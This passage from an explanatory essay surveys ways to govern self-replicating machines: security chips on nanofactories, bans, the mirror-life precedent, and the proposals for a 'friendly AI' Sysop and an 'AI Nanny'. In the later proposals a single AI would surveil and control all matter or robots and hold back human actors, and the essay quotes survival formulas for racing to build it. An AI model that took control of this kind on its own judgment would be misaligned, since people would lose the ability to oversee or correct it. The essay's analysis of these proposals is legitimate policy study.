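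In the passage Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler says that such systems don't need to be able to move about, use natural resources or mutate in small steps. If he is right, nobody needs a free-living replicator to get the economic benefits of molecular manufacturing.

The factory as a whole can still replicate. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) worked out one design in detail and concluded that it should be able to duplicate itself. Freitas and Merkle say the same of an earlier Drexler design, in which no single device can copy itself but all the devices together can copy the factory. A nanofactory is therefore a directed factory, and its safety depends on the people who direct it. As Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology said in the Foresight Institute's *nanofactory design study prompts concern*, "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them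 might."

### What a security chip would do

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, wanted manufacturing confined to relatively large, self-contained nanofactories under central control. The Foresight Institute asked for encrypted instructions, audit trails and a way to trace every replicating system. A single security chip could enforce all of these requirements with methods that phones already use to reject unapproved software.

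Suppose the owner of a robotic workshop wants a second one:

1. **Signing.** A licensing body reviews the plans for the workshop. It then uses a secret key to produce a digital signature, a short code that matches only that file.
2. **Checking the design.** The owner loads the plans, and the chip uses the licensing body's public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed a single dimension, the check fails.
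3. **Checking the quota.** The chip looks up how many copies this workshop may still make. It subtracts one before work begins, so that cutting the power halfway through doesn't win the owner a free copy.
4. **Building or refusing.** If both checks succeed, the chip releases the instructions to the motors a few at a time. Otherwise nothing moves.
5. **Locking the copy.** The new workshop gets its own chip and serial number, and the old chip gives it a share of the remaining quota.
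6. **Logging.** The chip records the event, including any refusal, and sends a signed report to a registry. It stops working if it can't reach the registry for, say, a month.

The sharing in step 5 is essential. If the first machine and all its descendants share 100 permits, there can never be more than 101 of them. If each machine instead had its own quota of two copies, one machine would become 2,047 after ten generations, and the number would keep growing.

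This system handles accidents and inherited errors well. It also stops an ordinary thief, who would have a workshop but no permits. A better-equipped thief would bypass the chip by connecting the motors to another computer. To prevent that, each motor controller would also have to require a valid code. The Foresight Institute made a similar recommendation, to run the control signals throughout a device so that its parts would not work separately.

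The lock is strongest when the replicator can't make the chip. The chip is then a "vitamin part", one that must be supplied from outside, so whoever issues the chips controls how many machines can be built. An advanced enough fabricator could make blank chips, but a locked machine would reject them because they lack the issuer's secret keys.

### Why one unlocked machine is enough

These limits apply only to machines that contain the lock. Someone who gets a single unlocked fabricator can use it to build another, and after 30 doublings there would be about a billion machines that don't require a signature.

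The obvious precaution is to make locked fabricators refuse to build unlocked ones. A chip that searches for forbidden designs would have trouble doing this, because the owner could have the fabricator make the parts separately, and a motor or a gear looks the same whatever machine it will go into. A stricter rule would let fabricators build only designs that the licensing body has signed. This would close the loophole, but people could not make their own inventions until the body approved them. The Foresight Institute wanted nearly unrestricted access to the products of nanotechnology, which would be hard to reconcile with such a rule.

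Adding more safeguards helps much more against accidents than against attackers. If three independent safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, all three fail together once in a billion. But an attacker can disable them one at a time, so the effort required adds up instead of multiplying. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, mentions a scheme by Freitas and Merkle that lists 137 design properties of replicators, each a possible control point. He accepts, however, that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get round most built-in controls.

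The risk that someone will break a lock grows with the number of machines. Suppose a billion locked fabricators each have a different owner, and one owner in a million tries to break the lock. If each of those thousand people has only a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 23,000.

The lock is even less effective on macroscopic replicators, because people can build an unlocked one with ordinary machine tools. It would be more effective on nanoscale machines. According to Phoenix in the Foresight Institute's *nanofactory design study prompts concern*, the basic fabricator needs significant research, but present engineering is enough for the rest of a nanofactory. If the first nanofactories all had locks, a rival who couldn't break them would have to repeat that research, so the locks would be effective for about as long as the first developer stayed ahead.

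### Locks on DNA, 3D printers and AI chips

Companies that make DNA to order already have to decide which designs to refuse. Many check the customer and compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign known toxins so that screening software would miss them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

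The two results differ partly because good screening software does little if a supplier doesn't run it or ignores its warnings. In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, and an executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory are even more like a fabricator, because no outside company has to see the order and the machine itself has to block dangerous requests.

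Lawmakers in several American states, including New York and California, have proposed requiring 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. Photocopiers already block the copying of many banknotes, which they recognize by a special pattern that central banks print on the notes. Gun parts carry no such pattern, so a printer would have to determine from a long list of movements whether a tube belongs to a gun or a bicycle pump. People can also already build a RepRap without such a block, using ordinary parts and software that anyone may edit.

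AI chips are the most promising of the three. The United States restricts exports of its best ones to China, but the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to verify their location. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server.

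Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, has developed optional software that lets customers check where their chips are. It has argued strongly against "kill switches", saying that hackers could use them too. The same objection applies to a security chip that can shut down every robotic workshop in a country.

Location checks might work for advanced chips because very few factories can make them and a stolen chip can't make more. A replicator with high closure wouldn't depend on those few factories, and a stolen one could make copies of itself.

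### What became of the Foresight Guidelines

The workshop's participants hoped that developers would adopt the guidelines voluntarily. Their model was the US National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA, which privately funded biologists followed even though they didn't have to. The basic rule for nanotechnology was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Companies that complied might get cheaper insurance, an incentive that grew out of a suggestion by Bill Joy.

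Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle, became the first corporate supporter of the rules in June 2000. Freitas and Merkle report that Zyvex's president wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge of compliance before paying for advanced research. Dyson thought the rules were perhaps a little too cautious but expected people to relax them with experience.

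Jacobstein, who edited the later versions of the guidelines, says open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made wider support harder to get. He turned the guidelines into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. The scorecards were probably easier to accept, but a developer who violates the guidelines can still report a high score.

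The guidelines reached Congress. Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil testified to the House Science Committee in April 2003. Freitas and Merkle say the guidelines helped shape an amendment to the House's nanotechnology bill. The amendment called for a study of whether nanotechnology needed safety standards, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies and the distribution of molecular manufacturing.

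Section 5(c) of the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) orders a study of standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law dropped only the distribution of molecular manufacturing from that part of the list. Freitas and Merkle wrongly complained that it kept only a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures. But the Act required nothing of anyone who might build a replicator.

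The job went to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Its report *A Matter of Size* (2006) focused its analysis of responsible development on current research into environmental, health and safety effects, such as the damage that carbon nanotubes can do to the lungs of mice and rats. The choice is understandable, because workers were already handling those materials.

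## Bans, from the most dangerous designs to the whole technology

Guidelines and built-in limits constrain only the people who choose to adopt them. A law could instead forbid dangerous machines, and the proposals differ mainly in how many machines they cover. The narrowest would forbid only free-living replicators. A wider ban would cover robots that combine certain abilities, whether or not they copy themselves. The widest would stop work on the whole technology. People are more likely to break a ban that makes them give up something they value, and a wide ban would make them give up far more than a narrow one.

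### Forbidding only free-living replicators

Freitas proposed the narrowest ban in 2000, alongside his calculations about grey goo. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he called for an immediate international moratorium on "all artificial life experiments implemented as nonbiological hardware". By artificial life he meant autonomous foraging replicators, also called free-living replicators.

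He exempted biology, because laboratories around the world already tacitly accepted the US National Institutes of Health's rules. He also exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. Engineers would still have safer ways to build replicators, such as the broadcast architecture.

Phoenix and Drexler agreed in 2004 that people can and should prohibit the construction of "anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine". Drexler had promoted molecular manufacturing for two decades, and the ban would have done little to hinder it because nanofactories would remain legal.

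Phoenix and Drexler's wording covers only nanoscale replicators. Freitas's has no size limit, so it would also forbid a macroscopic replicator that dug its own ore and built its own power supply. It would even forbid Dyson's egg machines on an asteroid, unless the law made an exception for space.

Feynman's Autofac would remain legal because its owner has to supply it with castings and starter packs. But an owner could gradually make it self-sufficient by adding a windmill, then a furnace for scrap metal, then a robot to collect the scrap. The law would have to specify when the workshop becomes free-living. A limit on closure, such as 90%, wouldn't work well, because a machine above the limit might still lack one essential part. A better test is whether the machine could make a working copy if all deliveries stopped. Inspectors would have to judge this by analyzing the design instead of running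 the machine, since a machine that could pass the test would already be illegal.

Freitas and Merkle argue that society already regulates most technologies according to how dangerous each version is. Anyone can buy a road flare, only licensed professionals can buy large fireworks, and treaties restrict nuclear explosives to a handful of countries. Freitas and Merkle expect the products of molecular manufacturing to fall into similar classes. The comparison is imperfect because the owner of a legal replicator might turn it into an illegal one with new software and a few extra tools, while nobody can turn a flare into a nuclear weapon. A ban on only the most dangerous replicators therefore needs inspections of the machines it allows, or locks on them.

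The ban's great advantage is that hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to break it. If grey goo is as useless to companies and armies as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought, they would give up almost nothing by complying. The ban would do less to stop a blackmailer or a reckless hobbyist. Freitas and Merkle accept this, pointing out that drug users and outlaw regimes break existing bans too.

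### Forbidding combinations of abilities in robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examine a wider kind of ban. They are concerned with hijacking rather than replication, and warn that a single software update might put millions of robots under an attacker's control. In their example, hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to the oil tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the roads that emergency services need.

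They are most worried about robots that combine high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run general AI. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can't do much harm, but a hacked humanoid can do many of the things a person can. Among the rules they suggest considering are:

- Keep general AI out of the software that directly controls mobile robots, and use narrower AI for navigation and individual tasks.
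- Don't let general AI write or download control software for robots unless a person authorises and supervises it.
- Block wireless signals except from authorised controllers, and install updates only by cable at authorised charging stations.
- Ban weapons on civilian robots.
- Ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits can't justify the extreme risk.

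They also recommend giving each robot only the sensors, strength and computing power it needs for its job. That is good advice for a simple machine like a lawnmower, but it is harder to apply to a robotic workshop, which is valuable because it can make many different things.

These rules would cover only some self-replicating robots. A humanoid that could run a machine shop, fetch its own materials and make another humanoid would probably have the dangerous combination. The Autofac would not, because its arms never leave the shed and its AI runs in a distant data centre. The rule on hazardous materials is the most useful starting point. If lawmakers extended it to machines that make complete copies of themselves, a person would have to approve some step of each copy, and every legal replicator would be a directed factory.

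Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, broad restrictions that governments could adopt without regretting the economic cost. The abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous when someone hijacks it. A ban also requires agreement that it is necessary and a way to check compliance. Some builders would deliberately break the rules, others would follow the wording but defeat its purpose, and there might be too many robots to inspect. Vermeer and colleagues therefore prefer most restrictions to depend on the setting. For example, robots could work in most homes and offices, but not in military command centres.

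A country that keeps the ban could give up a great deal of growth if automated factories can double their output every year, as Forethought and Binder estimate. After five years, a country whose industry did this would produce 32 times as much as before, while one that kept the ban and grew by 3% a year would produce only 16% more. Governments are unlikely to accept that gap for long unless their rivals accept the same limits. Vermeer and colleagues report that China treats humanoid robots as a key area of technological competition, and they want the United States to consider defending its own robotics industry. Both positions probably make a mutual restriction harder to negotiate.

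### Giving up the whole technology

In his 2000 essay, Joy called for relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because small groups might be able to use them without rare materials or large facilities. Self-replication made the danger worse because a replicator, unlike a bomb that explodes only once, can make many copies of itself.

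Joy's best precedent was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. As he described the reasoning, inventing these weapons would take an enormous effort, but other countries and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country that invented them would be creating a threat to itself. The argument applies even better to self-replicating machines, because they make the copies themselves.

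The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a huge secret programme that violated it. The United States could still give up the weapons because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Giving up automated industry would be a much larger sacrifice.

Freitas and Merkle argue that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. They expect attempts to block the research to fail, and to slow defensive work by responsible groups more than anyone else's work. They add that the world would lose the economic, environmental and medical benefits. They concede that a perfectly effective ban might in theory prevent the harm, but they don't believe anyone could enforce one on every group forever.

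Some invented dates show when their argument works. Suppose that without a ban, someone could build a dangerous replicator in 20 years and defenders could stop it in 25, leaving five years without protection. If a ban delayed attackers by 10 years and defenders by 20, the danger would start in year 30, but the unprotected period would last 15 years. If the ban delayed both sides equally, the danger would start later and the unprotected period would still last five years. If no defence were possible, only the length of the attackers' delay would matter.

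A ban on all molecular manufacturing might well delay defenders more than attackers, because law-abiding laboratories would stop first and a nanoscale shield needs the same technology as the replicators it fights. Freitas's narrower moratorium largely avoids this problem by allowing simulations and safer replicators. This argument against a ban is also weaker for macroscopic replicators, since police and armies could fight them with ordinary machines.

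### What the explosives act shows

Freitas and Merkle support their case with a historical example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. In 1875, he says, Britain was so worried about high explosives that it barred all private experiments with explosives and rockets. As a result, he argues, German missiles bombarded London "rather than the other way around".

Under the Explosives Act, the British Interplanetary Society, an amateur group formed in 1933, could not legally build and test its own rockets. But the Act was mainly a licensing system for making, storing and selling explosives. It let people make small quantities for chemical experiments, and it didn't stop government scientists, who were developing military rockets by the late 1930s.

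The German case doesn't fit the argument well either, because the Nazi government also ended private rocket tests. The V-2, the ballistic missile that hit London from 1944, came from a very expensive army programme. Reynolds is partly right, since the army recruited some of its engineers, including Wernher von Braun, from an amateur rocket club, and Britain might have had more rocket engineers if its own clubs had been free to experiment. But military spending explains much more of the difference than the law does.

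The example also gives little support to Freitas and Merkle's point about defence, because British rockets of the same kind could not have shot down a V-2 in flight. At most, it shows that restricting private research in one country doesn't restrain a foreign army. That is a good reason to make a ban international, but it doesn't show that every ban is worse than none.

### What an imperfect ban could still do

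A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone forever, because it can delay builders and make them easier to notice. An illegal project can't openly advertise for engineers, raise money or ask other researchers for help with its problems.

Suppose a legal project would take three years and an illegal one would take eight, and investigators have a 20% chance of discovering any project in a given year. A ban would then cut the chance that a project finishes undiscovered from 51% to 17%. It would also let the police stop a dangerous project once they find it, when they might otherwise have no power to act until somebody gets hurt.

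A ban also makes the search easier, because an order for suspicious parts becomes a reason to investigate. Without a ban, investigators might have to work out which of hundreds of companies legally building free-living replicators was dangerous.

A ban works much better when few people try to break it. With ten independent illegal projects instead of one, each with a 17% chance of staying hidden, the chance that at least one stays hidden is 84%. A ban is therefore most useful early, while building a replicator takes an expert team and many years. Once people can download a design and make it at home, a ban can delay them very little. The bans on combinations of abilities face many potential violators from the start, because so many people can profit from building capable robots.

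### Mirror life as a test case

Scientists are already trying to prevent one kind of free-living replicator, called mirror life. This hypothetical form of life would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, which differ from the originals as a left hand differs from a right. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars, while a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

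Freitas's moratorium would have exempted mirror cells as biology, and the rules he relied on didn't stop the US National Science Foundation from funding research towards them. According to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, Kate Adamala, one of the four principal investigators on that grant, later became the lead author of the best-known warning against mirror life.

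Adamala and 37 other scientists from nine countries published the warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had once seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that their own analysis convinced them of the danger.

WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) sets out the main reasons. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might not detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections and spread through soil and water like an invasive species. Only a few existing antibiotics would work against them. Researchers could probably develop new drugs and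 vaccines for people, but WHO thinks protecting every affected species would likely be impossible.

The benefits look small by comparison. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. The 2024 paper therefore recommends against creating mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This would rule out even mirror bacteria that depend on an artificial nutrient, the safeguard the Yale team tested. A single failure of that safeguard could be disastrous if nothing outside the laboratory can stop the bacteria that escape.

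The danger is still uncertain because nobody has a mirror organism to study. Such an organism would start at a disadvantage because nature contains fewer nutrients it could use. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* points out, however, that someone might engineer it to digest more of them. British scientific advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The decision not to build a mirror organism rests on theory, as does the case against grey goo, but the theory is better because biologists can test how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules.

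### What institutions decided about mirror life

Most official bodies that looked at the question accepted the warning, but few went beyond recommendations. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that in February 2025 nearly 100 experts signed a statement against creating mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Wikipedia article *Mirror-image life* adds that a British government roundtable recommended preventing mirror organisms that can replicate, and that several philanthropic funders refuse to pay for work aimed at creating them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, proposes a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

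The strongest measure is a policy that the United States Government (2026) issued in July. It forbids federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. A researcher who fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose current funding and become ineligible for new grants for up to five years. The policy generally allows purely computational research, much as Freitas would have allowed simulations. But it doesn't make privately funded work a crime, and according to another footnote, stopping every American organisation would require new legislation.

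The policy also shows how hard it is to word a ban. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction to it, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules but thought this policy could prove too loose or too strict. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 were still on hold, and about half of them involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. According to the same report, no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

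Opinions also differ on which earlier steps to forbid. WHO says some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the machines inside a cell that would make mirror proteins. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments not to create mirror bacteria, and says regulating the technologies that lead to them needs more discussion. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years, so there is some time to settle the question.

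### Whether the same approach would work for robots

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Freitas and Merkle. They argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They would limit work on countermeasures, cooperate openly with China, and have the United States renounce mirror life even if it suspects other countries of pursuing it.

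The two sides differ mostly because they disagree about how well defences would work. Freitas and Merkle expect defences against replicators to work if people start early. Kalra and colleagues have little confidence in defences against mirror life, so they see little benefit in a head start, and trying to get one might convince a rival that a race had begun. Which argument applies to nanoscale replicators depends on whether anyone can build a working shield. For slow macroscopic replicators, Freitas and Merkle have the better case.

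The mirror-life researchers also had an unusually easy situation. Mint's opinion piece lists five conditions that made their restraint possible. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money was at stake, the community was small, no state was racing to create mirror life first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

Free-living nanoscale replicators meet several of these conditions today, since the field is tiny and nobody sells them. Capable robots meet almost none, because companies are investing heavily in them, governments compete over them, and most of the people who build them expect to do good. The mirror-life example therefore supports Freitas's narrow moratorium much more than it supports a ban on general-purpose robots or automated industry.

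Even for mirror life, the restraint has been tested for only about two years, during which nobody could have built the organism. It will not be properly tested until a laboratory is a year from success. According to The Biologist, the scientists who issued the warning believe that no one is actively trying to create mirror bacteria. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may still try, because they reject the warnings or think they can control the result.

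### Whether any law mentions self-replicating machines

The American nanotechnology act of 2003 mentions self-replicating machines only to order a study of them. A recital in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions AI models that copy themselves as a possible risk, but it concerns software, and recitals explain the law without imposing duties.

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) compared American, European and British rules for AI systems with physical bodies. They found an "alarming policy vacuum" on safety, nationally and internationally, apart from a UN resolution that began discussions on lethal autonomous weapons. They argue that existing robot rules are a poor fit for highly autonomous machines that keep learning after they leave the factory.

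International agreements cover living replicators more than mechanical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop microbes as weapons, which would presumably include mirror bacteria. In 2010 a scientific body under the UN's biodiversity convention urged caution about synthetic life. A delegate from the Philippines wanted none released into the environment until thorough assessments were done, and a campaigner called the result "a de facto moratorium", according to IPS's *U.N. Body Urges Caution on Synthetic Bacteria, Geoengineering* (2010). Other countries disputed the wording. The convention's members later agreed on a precautionary approach, according to *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology* (Saez, 2018). The United States has never ratified the biodiversity convention.

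None of these agreements clearly applies to a robotic workshop that copies itself from steel and electronics. Ordinary law would make its owner pay for any property the machines damaged, but only afterward, and only if the owner could afford it.

### The responses compared

A defector, in the table below, is a person, company or state that refuses to cooperate.

| Response | What it forbids | Who must cooperate | Which causes of failure it addresses | Whether one defector defeats it |
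|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Nothing by itself | Governments and suppliers, or everyone if it is total | Misuse, and arms races if rivals inspect one another | Yes, if the defector stays hidden |
| Active shield | Nothing by itself, but it destroys replicators it judges dangerous | Its builders and the countries it covers | Accident, inherited error and misuse | No, if it finds every copy in time |
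| Broadcast architecture and vitamin parts | Replicators that can copy themselves without outside supplies or signals | Designers | Accident and most inherited error | Yes, by leaving the limits out |
| Security chips | Copying without a permit | Every manufacturer and a licensing body | Accident, inherited error and ordinary theft | Yes, with one unlocked machine |
| Ban on free-living replicators | Building them in nonbiological hardware | All governments, though few people lose by complying | Accident, and some misuse through delay and detection | Yes, if the project succeeds in secret |
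| Ban on combinations of abilities | Some or all robots with mobility, skilled hands and general AI | Every major robot-making country | Hijacking and some other misuse | Not usually, unless the illegal robot can copy itself |
| Relinquishment | Research and use | Every country, company and laboratory, indefinitely | All causes while it holds | Yes, and the others may have no defence |
| Friendly AI | Whatever the AI decides to forbid | Its developers and anyone who could build a rival AI first | Possibly all causes | No, if the AI is in place first and can stop the defector |

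## The case for a friendly AI to manage replicators

Surveillance, shields, security chips and bans all need people to run them for as long as anyone can build a replicator. The case for a friendly AI begins with doubts that people can do this, partly because they may be too slow. If nanoscale replicators copy themselves in 100 seconds, their number could double 36 times during a one-hour meeting, turning one machine into 69 billion. People also live in rival states that keep secrets from one another, and officials who can inspect every workshop might use that access against their opponents. Even a good system may not last, since a 1% chance of collapse each year leaves it only a 37% chance of surviving a century.

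A sufficiently capable AI could watch every workshop at once, design defences against new kinds of replicator, and act within seconds. If it also reliably acted for humanity's good, it wouldn't take bribes or seize power for itself.

Speed matters much less for macroscopic replicators. If they double every year, a committee has time to meet for a month, so the case for putting an AI in charge of them depends on human rivalry, corruption and fatigue.

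### Why Yudkowsky wanted AI to come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, argued for this on the Extropians mailing list, whose members expected technology to transform humanity. In March 1999 another member, den Otter, quoted Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and perhaps as early as 2003. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself far beyond human ability, though he hoped his own project might build one by 2006.

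Yudkowsky (1999) feared war more than runaway machines, predicting that primitive nanotechnology would lead to destabilising competition and wars fought with "half-baked weapons". If advanced nanotechnology arrived all at once, he thought, the winner could take over the world without much trouble. That September he wrote that if the company Zyvex developed nanotechnology, he would fully support its conquering the world immediately so that nobody else could get the technology. His opponent in the argument had said that such "control freaks" scared him more than anything else about the future.

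By January 2001 Yudkowsky preferred to trust an AI. When another member, John Marlow, objected to creating something smarter than people and then giving it all the weapons, Yudkowsky replied that this was still a better idea than giving them to a human, because "We *know* what humans do with weapons."

If the main danger is war, many of the safeguards built into replicators don't help, because a checksum or an artificial fuel doesn't stop a government that wants a bigger army. Yudkowsky was willing to give an AI so much power because he needed something that could restrain governments.

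He also cared whether nanotechnology or superhuman AI arrived first. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then the arrival of superhuman AI, and a successful active shield would not help them build a friendly AI. If friendly AI came first, it could help them survive nanotechnology.

Bostrom made a similar case in a 2002 paper on risks to humanity's survival. He wrote that people would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) anyway, and that developing it early would reduce many other risks. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also expected superintelligence to speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences.

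Speed alone isn't enough, though. In the earlier example, replicators are 20 years away and defences are 25. An AI that made all this work ten times faster would cut the unprotected period from five years to six months, but it would also bring the first dangerous replicator forward to year two. Six months is still far too long if the machines double in minutes. The AI would have to develop the defences first and hold back the weapons.

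### What the AI would do

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described modest and ambitious roles for such an AI. In the modest version, AIs about as capable as people would hold ordinary jobs. An AI employed in nanotechnology might work enthusiastically on defences but flatly refuse to design weapons.

In the ambitious version, which he called the "Sysop Scenario" (after "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer), one AI becomes something like an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. People could do what they liked with their own matter until they threatened someone else. If a man tried to turn his property into a laser aimed at his neighbour's house, the matter would stop responding to his commands.

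In a footnote, Yudkowsky considered the danger that people who could copy themselves very quickly might use up everyone's resources. He suggested dividing the available matter among everyone alive at the start, and requiring anyone who created a new person to give that person a minimum share. This rule would also work for replicators. An owner with enough resources for 1,000 machines could never have more than 1,000, however fast the machines copied themselves. A shared quota on security chips does much the same thing, but the Sysop could also enforce the limit on machines without a chip.

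Yudkowsky preferred a single Sysop because he thought a world of many independent AIs would be unstable. He compared such a world to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. Most of the AIs might be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and take everything the others weren't defending. If defences were strong enough to prevent that, a tyrant could use them too, and nobody could rescue the victims.

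He wanted the AI itself to work out whether the Sysop Scenario was a good idea, rather than have programmers impose it in advance. If the AI concluded that giving one entity so much power was unsafe, it was supposed to leave the world with several independent civilisations.

Yudkowsky thought the AI could quickly get the physical means to act. Once it understood how proteins fold, it could order custom DNA from commercial laboratories and use the resulting proteins to build nanotechnology. AI systems have since become very good at predicting the shapes of natural proteins, but nobody has a nanofactory, so getting from protein folding to nanotechnology is evidently harder than he suggested.

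In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a less ambitious guardian, which he called an "AI Nanny". It would be powerful but limited, and would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create much more capable AI safely. Goertzel also wanted to put it in charge of humanity's robots. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a later journal article, describes a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers, whose job might be to delay superintelligence or prevent it for ever.

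Some of the nanny's instructions conflict. According to the reference page *nanny ai*, it would have to prevent any technology that could hinder it, but also hand over control to another AI at a set time. An AI powerful enough to replace the nanny could also hinder it, so the designers would have to write in an exception and hope that the nanny interpreted it as they intended.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most or all of the problems of friendly AI. That seems right for any AI that runs the world's robots, because if its goals were slightly wrong, it would already control robots that could build more robots.

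### The survival formula

On 13 January 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's chance of survival was the product of three probabilities:

survival = P(AI comes first) × P(friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to create AI makes it friendly)

If these were 50%, 80% and 50%, for example, the result would be 20%. Yudkowsky deliberately left out of the formula any futures in which replicators come first and people survive anyway, because he saw no way of developing nanotechnology that didn't end in a short war.

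He had been less sure in March 1999, when he conceded that people might learn to live with military nanotechnology. A few days earlier Billy Brown, another member of the list, had said that humanity had a very good chance of surviving without an early AI.

A better formula includes those futures:

S = a·q + (1 − a)·d

Here S is the chance of survival, a is the chance that AI comes first, q is the chance of survival if it does, and d is the chance of survival if replicators come first. Setting d to zero gives Yudkowsky's formula.

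The value of d matters because hurrying has a cost. A developer who cuts corners may raise a but lower q. Suppose haste raises a from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers q from 0.4 to 0.3. The effect on S depends on d:

| Survival if replicators come first (d) | S without haste | S with haste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

If nobody can survive replicators without AI, haste helps slightly. If people have even a one-in-five chance, it does harm. The break-even point is

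d* = (a₁q₁ − a₀q₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

where the subscript 0 means without haste and 1 means with it. In this example d* is 0.01/0.2, or 5%.

Yudkowsky's 1999 estimates allow a rough guess at his value of d. In a passage that Brown quoted, he called a good outcome from superhuman AI a "fifty-fifty coinflip". Even after allowing for everything that had to happen first, he thought this path to survival was ten times more likely than all the others combined. If his total of 30% is exact, then q is 0.5, a is about 0.55 and d is about 0.06. With these values, raising a to 0.7 would be worthwhile only if q stayed above about 0.41. He gave no such figures for the harm haste might do, and nobody had a good way to measure it.

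His argument about the order of the two technologies also fits into the formula. If replicators come first, people have to survive them and then survive the AI that follows, so

d = r·q₂

where r is the chance of surviving the replicators and q₂ is the chance of surviving the later AI. If r is 0.5 and q₂ is 0.4, d is 0.2. That is half of q if q is also 0.4, so AI should come first. But if the extra time for research doubled q₂ to 0.8, d would be 0.4 and the order would make no difference.

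Yudkowsky thought waiting would make things worse. He argued that nanotechnology could produce computers thousands or millions of times as powerful as a brain, and that anyone who owned one could then create an AI by brute force. He added that more computing power makes AI easier to build, but not necessarily friendly AI. If he was right, q₂ is lower than q, and the case for building AI first is stronger.

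These arguments are weak for slow macroscopic replicators. People have a good chance of defeating them with ordinary machines, so d is probably high. Robots that double every year also don't give everyone a superhuman computer. Under the formula, the case for haste is strongest when the replicators are nanoscale, the race is close and safety work takes little time.

### Whether anyone could trust it

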